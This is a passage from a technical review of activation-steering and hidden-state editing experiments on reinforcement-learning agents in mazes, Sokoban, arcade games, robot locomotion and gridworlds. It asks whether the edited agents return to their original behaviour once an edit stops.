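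Other results support redundancy more directly. Editing several channels worked better than editing one, even when the single edit was stronger. Setting channel 55 to zero weakened cheese-seeking only slightly. Subtracting the cheese vector, which covers every channel in the layer, almost eliminated it at the fork.

A follow-up on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), reports a similar result in the last convolutional layer. Zeroing 16 channels that seemed important changed the action probabilities a lot, but in the maze shown, the agent would still have gone to the cheese. The test is imperfect because some of those channels are never near zero in normal operation.

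Channels that track the cheese's position are not necessarily interchangeable. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze. The evidence supports a modest form of redundancy, in which many channels carry the cheese's position and the others still carry it after one is edited. It does not show that one channel compensates when another fails.

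Many of the failed edits can be explained without redundancy. Even if an edit changed every trace of the cheese's position, the agent would still be attracted to the corner, which is a competing goal rather than a second copy of the cheese goal. The 71.4% figure shows how often the agent goes to the corner or some other destination instead of real cheese. An edit that imitated cheese perfectly would presumably fail about as often.

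### What would happen if the edit stopped

Mini and colleagues kept the edit in place and found that it partly controlled the agent. They did not apply an edit for one step, remove it and track what the agent did next, so their study contains no direct evidence of recovery. Their path measure also cannot distinguish an agent that never responded to the edit from one that set off towards the target and turned back.

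The network has no memory, so once the edit stops, the agent behaves exactly like an unedited one on the same square. It would probably leave an empty side branch and head for the corner or the real cheese, but if the edit had brought it close to the real cheese, it would probably eat the cheese.

The researchers could have tested this with data they already had. They computed the unedited agent's action probabilities at every open square of many mazes, and these determine how likely the agent is to turn back from any square an edit takes it to.

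*Localizing goal misgeneralization* does include complete rollouts, though again under a sustained edit, which set channel 121 in the last convolutional layer to zero. The agent tends to move up when this channel's values are high, which is usually unhelpful when the cheese is in the bottom-right corner. In 1,000 such mazes, the unedited agent found the cheese in 40% and the edited agent in 52%. The edited agent succeeded in 157 mazes where the unedited one had failed, and failed in 35 where it had succeeded. Neither agent found the cheese in more than 40% of the mazes, so setting this one channel to zero was often not enough to change the outcome.

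### Agents with more than one target

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* (2026) extends the work to Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. The author trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, and tested it in a cross-shaped maze without locks. Each arm held one of the four objects, so the agent could go straight to any of them. It still collected the blue key 93% of the time.

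Adding the same number to every activation in one layer changed the agent's target. With +4.8 in a late convolutional layer, the agent collected the green key 94% of the time. With −5.8, it collected the red key 52% of the time, the highest rate for any negative value in that layer. Steering vectors like those Mini and colleagues used were far less effective. However, the author found it hard to predict which number would produce which target.

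This is partly explained by how the network represents its targets. The same channels respond to all four objects at different levels, with no separate channels for each key, and strongly negative values mark the places the agent has yet to visit. As the agent collects objects, the values around them rise towards zero. In one channel the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a positive number early on therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is already gone. This does not explain why negative numbers favour the red key.

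Setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms tested the mechanism more directly. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time, though no wall blocked the others. Zero is within the normal range for these activations, whereas many of the study's other edits pushed them to values the network would not normally produce.

This is much more complete control than Mini and colleagues achieved, and it is measured by which object the agent collects instead of by an action probability. The edits may have worked better partly because they covered many channels at once, which left fewer unedited copies of the target. The maze also made the task easier. A cross has only one junction, so a single decision nearly settles which object the agent collects, and an edit that works there might still fail on a route with ten forks. Most of the results come from one network at a single stage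 of training.

Activation edits failed to redirect an agent in a more open-ended game. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* describes an agent that gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Its network is a transformer with about 5 million weights that receives past observations as well as the current one. The author trained *probes*, simple models that take activations as input, to predict which goal the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observations did just as well, so the activations appeared to hold no extra information about goals. Using the probes' directions as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

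Unlike the steering vectors, changing the weights redirected the agent to a new goal. The author retrained copies of the agent to pursue single goals, such as hunting cows, and transplanted between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights into the original. The original then did as well at the new goal as the retrained copy. The author thinks this agent has separate reflexes for separate goals and no single internal record of its current goal that an edit could overwrite. The steering test looked at what the agent went on to pursue, so the vectors may still have changed some individual moves.

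## Sokoban agents that replan when the edit stops

Mini and colleagues left their edits in place for the whole run, and their maze network had no memory. Other researchers have edited Sokoban agents whose network stores the intended route in a hidden state. In one demonstration, they edited the agent's activations for the first four steps and then stopped. The agent abandoned the route the edits had marked out and took a shorter one.

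### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the agent moves around an 8 × 8 grid of floor and walls and must push four boxes onto four target squares. It pushes a box by walking into it and cannot pull. A level ends when every box is on a target or after about 120 steps. The agent loses a little reward with each step, so training favours short solutions.

The main experiments used a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers with 32 channels each, and every channel is a grid of activations laid out like the board. For each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, for nine rounds of computation, and then carries its hidden state over to the next move.

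This type of network learned to play by reinforcement learning alone. Nobody programmed it to plan or gave it the rules of the game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained one that solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) trained theirs about eight times as long, and it solved 99.3% of such levels and 76.6% of a harder set.

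### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never.

A probe takes the 32 activations at one square in one layer, computes a score for each answer as a weighted sum, and predicts the answer with the highest score. Repeating this for all 64 squares produces a map of arrows, which usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Similar probes that received only the board did far worse, so the network must be computing most of the information that the probes read.

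Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box probe that predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

The plan is rough at first and improves as the network keeps computing. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which pushing the nearest box straight onto its target blocks the corridor to another box. The agent made this mistake every time. But when the researchers had it stand still for a few steps before moving, it solved the vast majority of these levels.

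The board did not change during those steps, so the agent revised its plan without seeing the result of any move. An agent could presumably correct an edited plan in the same way before acting on it. But the network still receives the image of the board at every step, so the correction could come from the image even when it has not changed.

### Holding an agent on a longer route

To test whether the arrows control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent walks along one of these routes to reach the boxes in *Agent-Shortcut* levels, and pushes a box along one of them to a target in *Box-Shortcut* levels. The unedited agent takes the short route, and the edit was meant to make it take the long one.

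The edit uses the probes' own weights. At each chosen square,

g′ = g + w

where g is the list of 32 activations at that square in one layer and w is the probe's list of weights for the desired answer. The researchers added the weights for "never" at the squares along the short route. They also added the weights for a direction at the start of the long route, pointing along it.

An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route, so the results measure a long-horizon effect. The control edits used random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates, averaged over five sets of probes.

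| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers made the 200 levels in each column by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The controls for agent routes varied widely. In layer 3, the five random sets had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so some random vectors must have sent the agent the long way quite often. Disturbing the short route in almost any way may sometimes be enough to do this. The box result in layer 3 is lower, but the comparison with the controls is cleaner because random vectors almost never had the same effect.

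The direction part of the edit stopped once the agent stepped onto the first square of the long route or pushed the box off its starting square. The "never" part, which blocked the short route, continued at every step until the level ended. The 98.8% therefore shows that a sustained edit can keep an agent off its preferred route for a whole level, but not whether the agent would have stayed on the long route without the block.

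In a further experiment, Bush and colleagues removed the "never" edit and left only the direction edit, so no edit held the agent to the long route after its first step. Success rates fell much further for agent routes than for box routes. The researchers suggest that the agent plans its own route mainly by avoiding squares marked "never", and plans box routes in some other way.

Another possible reason is that a wrong step is easier to undo than a wrong push. An agent that has taken one step along the wrong path can turn round, but to reverse a push it has to walk to the far side of the box, if there is room. The success rates are not enough to test this, because they do not distinguish an agent that never entered the long route from one that entered it and came back.

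The researchers also varied the strength of the edit and how many squares of the long route it covered, from none to three. Edits of intermediate strength worked best. Covering more squares helped when the edit was weak but hurt when it was strong, probably because the combined change pushed the activations outside their normal range.

A short edit can be enough when it helps the agent towards its goal. In the 200 trap levels, Bush and colleagues edited the agent's activations to make it push the first box out of the way, step into the corridor, or both. They stopped editing as soon as the agent moved the box. The agent then solved levels that it otherwise always failed. The edit had the same effect as extra time to plan, and once the box was out of the way, a good plan led into the corridor.

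How well each arrow worked depended heavily on the layer. In layer 2, the arrow into the corridor worked very well, while the arrow for the box did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the corridor arrow. A researcher who tried the box arrow only in layer 2 might wrongly conclude that the agent had resisted the edit.

### Changing one decision on hard levels

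Bush and colleagues tested their edits on simple, handmade levels. Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult levels from a standard collection and measured whether an edit changed the agent's action as intended. Because this effect is short-horizon, their figures are not comparable with the success rates above.

They also used a more precise edit:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the list of activations at a square, p is the probe's list of weights for the desired direction, and h·p is the probe's score for that direction. The edit makes the smallest change to h that raises the score to α. If α is 30 and the score is 12, the edit raises the score by 18. If the score is already 35, the edit does nothing. The researchers also set the scores for the other four answers to zero.

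This edit, unlike a fixed vector, adjusts to the network's current activations. If the network lowered the score again between steps, the next edit would be correspondingly larger. To escape such an edit while it was still running, an agent would have to use activations that the edit did not control.

For box directions, the edit worked in 49.3% of cases on average. Many failures seemed to occur when the new direction would have left a box stuck, for instance against a wall it would later have to leave. The researchers therefore added a best-case measure, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. On this measure, the edit succeeded 82.5% of the time.

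The higher figure is not strong evidence that stuck boxes explain the failures, because three tries would raise the success rate about this much whatever the cause. If three attempts each succeeded independently with probability 0.493, at least one would succeed 87% of the time.

If the agent refuses pushes that would trap a box, the edit never changed its action, so the refusal is not a recovery. Redundancy or a separate check for bad pushes could have outweighed the edited arrow.

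Edits to the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases on average and 20.7% at best, although Bush and colleagues had found it easier to redirect the agent's walking than its boxes. The results probably differ because the edits were made in different situations. A later study by some of the same researchers found that the representation of the agent's own path affects its action only when it is not pushing a box. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent chooses its route before it reaches any boxes.

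### After the edit stops

The clearest example of an agent replanning after an edit stops comes from an almost empty level. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the box-direction arrows on the first four steps, and the agent followed them each time. When they removed the edit on the fifth step, the agent computed a simpler path to the target and took it instead of continuing along the edited route.

When the edit stops, the agent returns to its original goal by a good path from the new position, and that path need not rejoin the old route. Suppose a target lies six squares to the right of a box, so that six pushes would be enough. If an edit makes the agent push the box up four squares, the box then needs at least ten pushes, six to the right and four down. The agent can make them in any convenient order, so the box may reach the target without passing through its starting square again.

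Taufeeque and colleagues claim more broadly that "in most cases" the agent forms a better plan and follows it once they stop imposing a poor one. They do not report how often this happened, how many levels they tried, or how much worse the imposed plans were. The claim is plausible given how the network plans, but apart from this general statement, the published evidence for it is one illustrated level.

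In another handmade level, the effect of an edit lasted. A single box stood next to its target, and the agent had two equally good paths. Without an edit, it took three steps to the right, returned to the start and then went left. When the researchers edited the arrows for the right-hand path on the first step only, the agent followed that path all the way. The same edit for the left-hand path also worked and removed the three wasted steps.

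The two results are compatible, because a policy that reliably finds good routes can still be easy to steer between equally good ones. In the almost empty level, the agent could improve on the edited route, and it did so once the edit stopped. When two paths were equally good, the agent had no better route to switch to, so a brief edit toward either path was enough to determine which one it took.

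By comparison, changes to the board show when the agent gives up a plan that nobody has edited. Bush and colleagues added a wall across the agent's planned box route after the first step, and the agent formed a new plan in all five examples they show. When they instead removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of five examples and kept its old plan in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives.

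If so, an edited plan might last when it forms a complete and workable route, even if a shorter one exists. These five examples are illustrations, not a random sample, so three out of five does not estimate how often the agent would switch.

### How the network extends and prunes a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered the network from the 2024 study to find out how it builds its plans. They found that individual channels represent the moves directly, so the researchers could follow a plan without probes. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means the agent will push a box right when it is on that square. They call these *path channels*, and 59 of the network's 96 channels are of this kind.

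The network starts a plan from the image of the board, which activates short path segments next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. Its weights then extend these segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend a segment more strongly straight ahead than around a turn. When a segment from a box meets one from a target, the two form a complete route.

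Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a path also spread these negative values back along it, which erases the squares leading to a dead end and lets another route develop. In one large level, the search extended a path into a wall, the path faded, and the network found a route that worked. When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the network kept a plan that went through the wall.

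This test was repeated across 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for the channels that hold moves far in the future, and in 48.9% for those that hold moves due soon.

Competing directions at one square also suppress each other, which the researchers call a *winner-takes-all* mechanism. In a level with two equally good box routes, both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within about two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions' channels, both routes stayed active.

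This mechanism could explain why the edit lasted in the level with two equal paths. The edit gives one path a small advantage at the start, and the mechanism enlarges it until the agent's plans no longer include the other path. The explanation does not fit exactly, because the researchers found the mechanism among channels for box movements, while the edit concerned the agent's own movement.

The network relies on its memory of the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues erased the stored values of the path channels at each step and let the network recompute them from the latest observation. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels and 41.3% when they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels. The agent still solved some levels without any stored path, so it can rebuild part of its plan from the board alone.

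Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, all developed path channels and the same pattern of extension, and most showed the same suppression between directions. The mechanism is therefore not specific to one training run, although another type of network might plan differently.

### How an edited plan could disappear

Nobody has traced how an edited plan disappears from these channels, but the mechanism suggests a possible explanation. Suppose an edit adds an "up" arrow at a box's square when the best route goes right. While the edit lasts, "up" wins at that square, but elsewhere on the board the network keeps extending a path backwards from the target. When the edit stops, this path reaches the box and supports "right". Nothing on the other squares supports "up", so "right" wins and suppresses it.

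If the edited arrow points towards a dead end, negative values from the obstacle weaken it further. The agent's movement also removes edited arrows, because the new image after each move causes the network to delete the part of the plan it has just carried out. An edit that covers only the box's current square therefore places its arrow where the network is about to delete one. Little of that arrow may remain in memory by the time the edit stops.

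Taufeeque and colleagues suggest a related explanation for both the replanning and the refusal to make bad pushes. They edited only the current square of the box, target or agent, so the other squares may still have held information that contradicted the edit. They describe the result as a malfunction.

The first half of this suggestion fits the later findings. The plan is spread over many squares, and the arrow on each square depends partly on the arrows on neighbouring squares. An edit to one square therefore leaves most of the old plan intact, and the plan is redundant enough that the unedited squares together still indicate which way the box should go. Bush and colleagues' direction edit worked better when they also blocked the squares of the short route.

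In the path-channel study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues built a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the same target. Before the first step, they wrote both routes into the network's hidden state, each with its last two squares missing, and then let the network run without further edits. It completed both routes, settled on the longer one and erased the shorter one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network settled on the shorter one.

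So a single change to the hidden state can have a lasting effect even when it leads to a worse route, provided it writes in most of that route. The network does not measure path length directly. It usually finds the shortest route because short routes need fewer rounds of extension and so connect first. A long route that is nearly complete from the start also needs few rounds, so it can connect first instead. However, this experiment set up the hidden state before the agent had formed a plan, and replacing an established plan halfway through a level could be harder.

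The word "malfunction" fits less well, because in the almost empty level the agent found a shorter path and followed it, as a working planner should from that position. Contradictory information could explain why an edit fails while it is running, but it may not be needed to explain why the agent returns to its original behaviour after the edit stops. The agent receives an image of the real boxes and targets at every step, and this input keeps starting new path segments from them. Even if an edit had changed every square consistently, these new segments could compete with the edited plan once the edit stopped.

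A second kind of redundancy could help the old plan return. The network has three to six box channels for each direction. Some hold moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others hold later ones. The winner-takes-all mechanism acts only on the short-term channels. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the later move is held in a long-term channel and passes to a short-term one after the first move is over. An edit that suppressed only the short-term copy of a move might leave a long-term copy that could replace it. The researchers observed this transfer in ordinary play but did not test it after an edit.

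Both teams also trained a memoryless network, a ResNet, to play Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues found that theirs computes a new plan at every step and that its plans do not improve as the level goes on. Bush and colleagues could send theirs along the longer routes by repeating their edits, most successfully in the first layer. Like the maze agent, a ResNet would keep no trace of an edit once the edit stopped. In the DRC, some of the edited plan can survive in memory, so its return to its original behaviour in the almost empty level is more informative, because the network had to overwrite whatever the edit had left behind.

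These results don't show how much the new route depended on traces of the edit in memory and how much on the box's new position. A useful comparison would be an unedited agent that starts with the box in the same place. The choice of starting position matters because moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can switch the network to a different plan, and Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues could not explain why.

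The most effective edits may also change the agent's plan the least. They target four channels that collect the next action from the path channels and pass it to the part of the network that selects the move. Editing these four made the agent take a different action in 99.7% of cases, compared with 86.3% for edits to the box-movement channels. But the four channels hold only the next action, and the route remains in the path channels. After such an edit, the agent would probably resume its old plan, or replan if the changed move had made the old plan unworkable. The researchers did not follow the agent beyond the edited action, so the edits may have given them almost no control over the rest of the level.

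## Recurrent agents pushed out of their usual hidden states

Li and colleagues added random noise to their agents' hidden states, which usually appeared to return to their normal cycle. However, the noise contained no plan or goal, so it was very different from the deliberate Sokoban edits, which wrote a particular plan into the network's memory. What the agents observed next may also have helped their hidden states return.

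### Attractors and limit cycles

An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from anywhere nearby. The starting states that lead to it form its *basin of attraction*. The simplest attractor is a *fixed point*, a single resting state such as a pendulum hanging still. A *limit cycle* is an attractor that forms a loop. The system repeats the same sequence of states and returns to it after a small push.

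Suppose a point circles a centre, moving 30 degrees further round at each step, and its distance R from the centre follows the rule

R(t+1) = 1 + 0.5·(R(t) − 1)

A point at distance 1 stays at distance 1. If a push moves it out to 1.8, its next distances are 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1, so it is soon almost back on the circle. But if a push moves it 60 degrees ahead along the circle, it stays two steps ahead permanently. A system's position along its loop is its *phase*, and a push can leave the phase permanently early or late even when the system returns fully to its limit cycle.

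One network can have several limit cycles. Brown University's *Artificial neural network reproduces gait patterns of four-legged animals* (2026) describes a network of 24 artificial neurons that produces five gaits, including trotting and walking, and switches between them without any change to its parameters. Pushing the network into another gait's basin of attraction could therefore have a lasting effect.

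### How the agents came to run in loops

Li and colleagues trained some agents in mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, where each agent saw only the 3 × 3 squares around it and had to remember the rest. Other agents played arcade games such as CoinRun, Jumper and Heist from images of the screen. The agents used three kinds of recurrent network, trained with either PPO or evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and favours those that score well.

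Each agent played the same level several times in a row. When it reached the goal, the environment put it back at the start, but its hidden state carried over. After exploring for a while, the agent settled on a route and repeated it, and its hidden state then traced a closed loop once per episode.

The resets help to produce this loop, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and they may also help an agent recover from a push, because each reset erases any difference in position that the push caused. An agent in one long maze without resets would not get this help.

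### The noise test

The researchers first recorded the hidden states of a settled agent on a fixed level. They then chose one step, t\*, and changed the hidden state there to

h̃(t\*) = h(t\*) + εδ

Here δ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each number in the hidden state, and ε sets the size of the noise. The researchers kept the weights fixed and added no more noise after that step. They repeated the test with different random draws on many levels, then plotted the disturbed paths over the original one.

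The two games with slow returns were Bossfight, in which the agent faces enemies and their projectiles, and Bigfish, in which it hunts moving prey. The hidden state in these games could make long excursions before approaching a stable pattern, though it partly settled on some levels. Li and colleagues suggest that success in both games depends on reacting to whatever is on the screen, so the agent rarely repeats a short sequence of observations and actions that could bring its hidden state back.

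They don't report the noise size ε, so we can't tell whether the agents withstood a tiny disturbance or one as large as the hidden state itself. They also don't report how many steps a return took, and they set no threshold for how close a path had to come to count as recovered, so recovery is judged by eye from the plots.

### Limits of the two-dimensional plots

The hidden states in the study contained roughly 256 to 512 numbers. The researchers reduced them to a flat plot with *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The noise they used spreads evenly over all directions. With 256 directions, a plane chosen in advance captures only about √(2/256), or 9%, of the noise's length. The plot therefore misses most of the disturbance from the start, and a path that rejoins the loop there could still be far from it in other directions.

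The choice of directions may matter too. Li and colleagues fitted them to the undisturbed path, so the plots show what changes as the agent goes round its loop. The goal's location stays the same, so a memory of it might barely appear in them.

Another of their measurements avoids this problem. Like Young and Pugeault, they ran nearly identical copies of an agent and its environment and measured the growth rate of the gap between them, but they included the hidden state and averaged over 1,000 steps. In the three combinations of task, network and training method they show, the rate was mostly negative for trained agents, so the gap shrank, while in randomly initialised networks the gap grew.

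This is better evidence of return than the plots, but only for tiny disturbances. It also does not show that the return was fast. For example, with a growth rate of −0.005 per step, less than 1% of the gap would remain after 1,000 steps. But the gap would take 139 steps to halve, and an agent could make many wrong moves in that time.

### Did the network correct itself?

The return would be internal if the network restored its hidden state without relying on changed observations. Researchers could test this by replaying recorded observations to the disturbed network, whatever actions it chose. If the environment responded to those actions instead, a wrong turn would produce new observations, which could correct the hidden state.

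Li and colleagues write that in the noise test "the environment dynamics and observation stream are otherwise unchanged", which could mean that they replayed the recording or just that they added no noise to the observations. Their explanation of the Bossfight and Bigfish results makes more sense if the games were responding to the agent. The noise test therefore does not establish that the return was internal.

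The growth-rate measurement offers some indirect support. In a grid maze, a tiny nudge to the hidden state rarely changes an action, so the nudged and original copies of the agent usually receive the same observations. If the gap between their hidden states still shrinks, the cause must be how the network processes those observations.

The researchers held the observations fixed in the experiment mentioned earlier, where most of the stable loops produced the wrong actions. They started a network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it the same recorded loop of observations for 1,000 steps. Many of these runs settled into stable loops, but not all into the same one. So the memory can settle even when the agent's actions don't affect its observations, but the loop it settles into depends on its starting state. A large enough push could therefore leave it in a wrong loop. In a live environment,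 the wrong actions would change the observations and break that loop, which might return the agent to its original behaviour or move it further away.

Even under replay, the observations would partly cause the return, because the recording contains what the agent would have observed without the push. A fast return can therefore reflect a short memory, since a network that forgets quickly will soon match the recording again, and a memoryless one would do so in a single step.

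Li and colleagues also analysed one maze agent's network without its inputs. Their calculation indicated that small deviations would shrink at each of 50 points along the agent's loop. But the calculation treats the hidden state as changing continuously, whereas the network updates it in steps. An update that multiplied a deviation by −1.5 at each step would pass this check, even though the deviation would grow.

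An agent can be unstable even when its network is stable. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained a recurrent network to bring a moving mass to rest at a target when it could observe only the mass's position. Early in training, the network's recurrent connections have almost no effect, so a push to its hidden state disappears within a step. But the closed loop of network and mass is unstable, because the policy pushes the mass back in proportion to its distance from the target without allowing for its speed, and the mass overshoots further each time.

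In their equations, a deviation at this stage grows by a factor of √(1 + k) per step, where k is how hard the policy pushes back per unit of distance. With k = 0.04, the factor is about 1.02, so a deviation grows 2.7-fold over 50 steps. A brief edit to the hidden state could set off this growth by changing a single push on the mass. The loop becomes stable later in training, once the network has learned to infer the speed.

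### Random noise and aimed edits

Random noise is a weak test of whether an agent can withstand a steering vector, because in a hidden state of 256 numbers, typically only about a sixteenth of the noise's length lies along any one direction.

Li and colleagues' results show that the effect of changing a hidden state depends heavily on which directions are changed. A maze agent starting with an empty memory most often needed about 250 steps to settle on the best route. This fell to about 50 when the researchers gave it the hidden state of an agent that had already settled. They then identified the directions in the hidden state most closely related to the shape of the agent's route. The agent still took about 50 steps when they randomised all the other directions, but about 250 when they randomised only the route-related ones.

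So a single edit at the start of an episode can affect the agent's behaviour long afterwards if it has the right content. However, the implanted memory was correct for the maze, so nothing the agent observed would have contradicted it. Implanting a memory of a different maze would be closer to steering the agent towards a new goal, and the agent might well return to its original behaviour.

*Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019) describes attempts to make a simulated rat perform a behaviour that did not fit its task. The researchers recorded the rat's network activity during a particular movement, then wrote the average recording into the network's memory while the rat was doing something else. During a task that required tapping an orb twice, this sometimes made the rat spin as it would when searching for something. Whether the edits worked depended on the rat's posture and what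 it was already doing, and they worked more reliably in layers closer to the motor output. The edits followed the timing of a real movement, so they contained far more usable information than random noise.

*Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* reports that some trained networks develop an extra negative feedback loop and react differently from others to a push along the direction that drives their output. Part of an agent's return to its original behaviour could therefore come from inside the network, but a result from one network may not hold for another.

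### Editing a walking robot's memory

In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) studied a simulated four-legged robot whose recurrent network controlled 12 joints. While the robot walked at 2 metres per second, they pushed its hidden state along the directions in which it normally varied most, rather than in random directions or towards a goal. The robot's sensors kept working, so they observed the return in a closed loop.

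The hidden state returned to its normal activity in less than half a gait cycle. Judging by gait timings in a follow-up study of the same robot, this is about 200 milliseconds, or ten control steps. The lasting effect depended on the direction of the push. A push along the path the hidden state was already following usually shifted the phase of the gait, like the point moved 60 degrees ahead on its circle. A push at right angles to the path had almost no effect. The hidden state could therefore be back on its usual loop while the robot's legs moved earlier or later than they would have without the push.

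Rush and colleagues also set the network's sensory input and speed command to zero. The hidden state of their most robust controller then settled at a fixed point instead of continuing to cycle. A speed command of zero is an instruction to stand still, so the cycling may have stopped for that reason rather than because the walking rhythm depends on the sensors. The result does not show whether the rhythm would continue if the researchers froze the observations in the middle of a walk.

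In another test, they set the hidden state to zero. A less robust controller kept walking, and they interpret this as a sign that it relied more on its sensors and less on its memory. An agent that copes poorly with physical pushes can therefore still withstand an edit to its memory, because it makes little use of that memory.

### Training with physical pushes

Rush and colleagues trained some of their controllers with random forces on the robot's body. At every step, a push had a 1% chance of starting and, once started, a 2% chance of ending, so pushes lasted about a second on average. Each had a strength of up to 0.23 times the robot's weight in each direction. After this training, the best controller, which had learned from sequences of 16 steps, withstood brief sideways shoves of about three times the robot's weight. Another controller, trained on sequences of four steps, was less robust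 and improved less from training with pushes.

The follow-up, *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (2024), separated the effect of the pushes from the effect of the training terrain. A controller trained on slopes, stairs and rough ground recovered 21.0% of the time from shoves of three times body weight. Adding random pushes to that training raised the figure to 76.1%. But adding pushes to training on flat ground alone did not help, and may have made the controller slightly worse. The controllers in the 2023 study had all trained on varied terrain, which may be why pushes helped them.

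Recovery depended as much on the timing of the shove as on the controller's training. The most robust controller recovered from 98% of these shoves when they came at the start of the gait cycle, but from only 5% when they came 200 milliseconds later. A phase shift from an edit to the hidden state could therefore determine whether the robot recovers from its next shove, even though the hidden state has returned to its loop.

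The recovery rates measure how often the robot stayed up after a physical push, not how often its network recovered from an edit. Neither study compared how quickly the hidden state returned in controllers trained with and without pushes, so neither shows that training with pushes makes an agent recover better from activation edits.

More recently, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, pushed a four-legged robot in six directions during training. Their learned policy adjusts the footsteps and timing of a conventional controller that can already trot unaided. Across a range of test pushes, the combined system survived 77.29% of the time on average, compared with 50.35% for a conventional controller alone. This comparison shows the benefit of adding a learned policy, but not how much of that benefit came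 from the pushes during training.

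## Route choice in a gridworld and passing in simulated football

Poupart and colleagues built a gridworld with two routes, in which a standard steering vector failed to change the agent's route. This failure could be mistaken for a return to its original behaviour. Their alternative, *policy gradient steering*, did change the route, and in simulated football it changed how a team played over whole matches.

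### A vector that misses the fork

In the gridworld, a wall stands between the start and the goal. The agent can go round it by the upper route (up, right, right, down) or the lower one (down, right, right, up). The researchers trained a small memoryless network to reach the goal by either route, then tried to make it prefer the upper one with *contrastive activation addition*. This method takes the average difference in activations between upper-route and lower-route runs and adds it to the network's activations at every step.

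Let h(s) be the activations when the agent is on square s. At the start, the network turns them into probabilities, about 0.42 for up and 0.54 for down, and a random draw then picks the move. Since the two kinds of run do not differ until that draw, comparing their activations at the start gives

h(start) − h(start) = 0

The researchers averaged over every step of each run, so their vector was not zero overall. Take one four-move run along each route, and call the squares after the start U₁, U₂, U₃ on the upper route and L₁, L₂, L₃ on the lower. The vector is then

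v = ¼[h(start) + h(U₁) + h(U₂) + h(U₃)] − ¼[h(start) + h(L₁) + h(L₂) + h(L₃)]

The two h(start) terms cancel, which leaves the difference between the activations on the upper squares and those on the lower ones. Adding v at the start makes the activations a little more like those on the upper squares. But the agent's moves on the upper squares are right, right and down, so there is no reason to expect v to make it go up, and v could even make it more likely to go down.

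The researchers steered the agent towards each route in turn. The table shows how often it took the route they wanted.

| Method | Upper route, when steering up | Lower route, when steering down |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.43 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.06 |
| Random vector | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 0.57 ± 0.08 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.41 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.08 |
| COAST | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 ± 0.13 | 0.92 ± 0.05 |
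| Policy gradient steering | 0.82 ± 0.07 | 0.83 ± 0.07 |

The method from *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which was designed for robots, weakened the agent's existing preference for one route, but the agent then took the two routes about equally often, regardless of which one the researchers wanted.

Steering in both directions is an easy way to detect an edit that misses its target, because an edit that controls a choice should have the opposite effect when its sign is reversed. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, ran this check on a language model that had to choose a wager of up to 1,000 francs. They had found a direction in its activations that distinguished gains and losses already cashed in from those still on paper. Adding and subtracting the direction both raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, and the median change was zero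 every time.

The contrast is zero only when both runs have the same observation at the fork and the agent has no memory. The maze agent's cheese vector avoided this problem because it came from comparing images with and without cheese. A recurrent agent may already hold its choice in memory when it reaches the fork.

### Other edits that miss the decision

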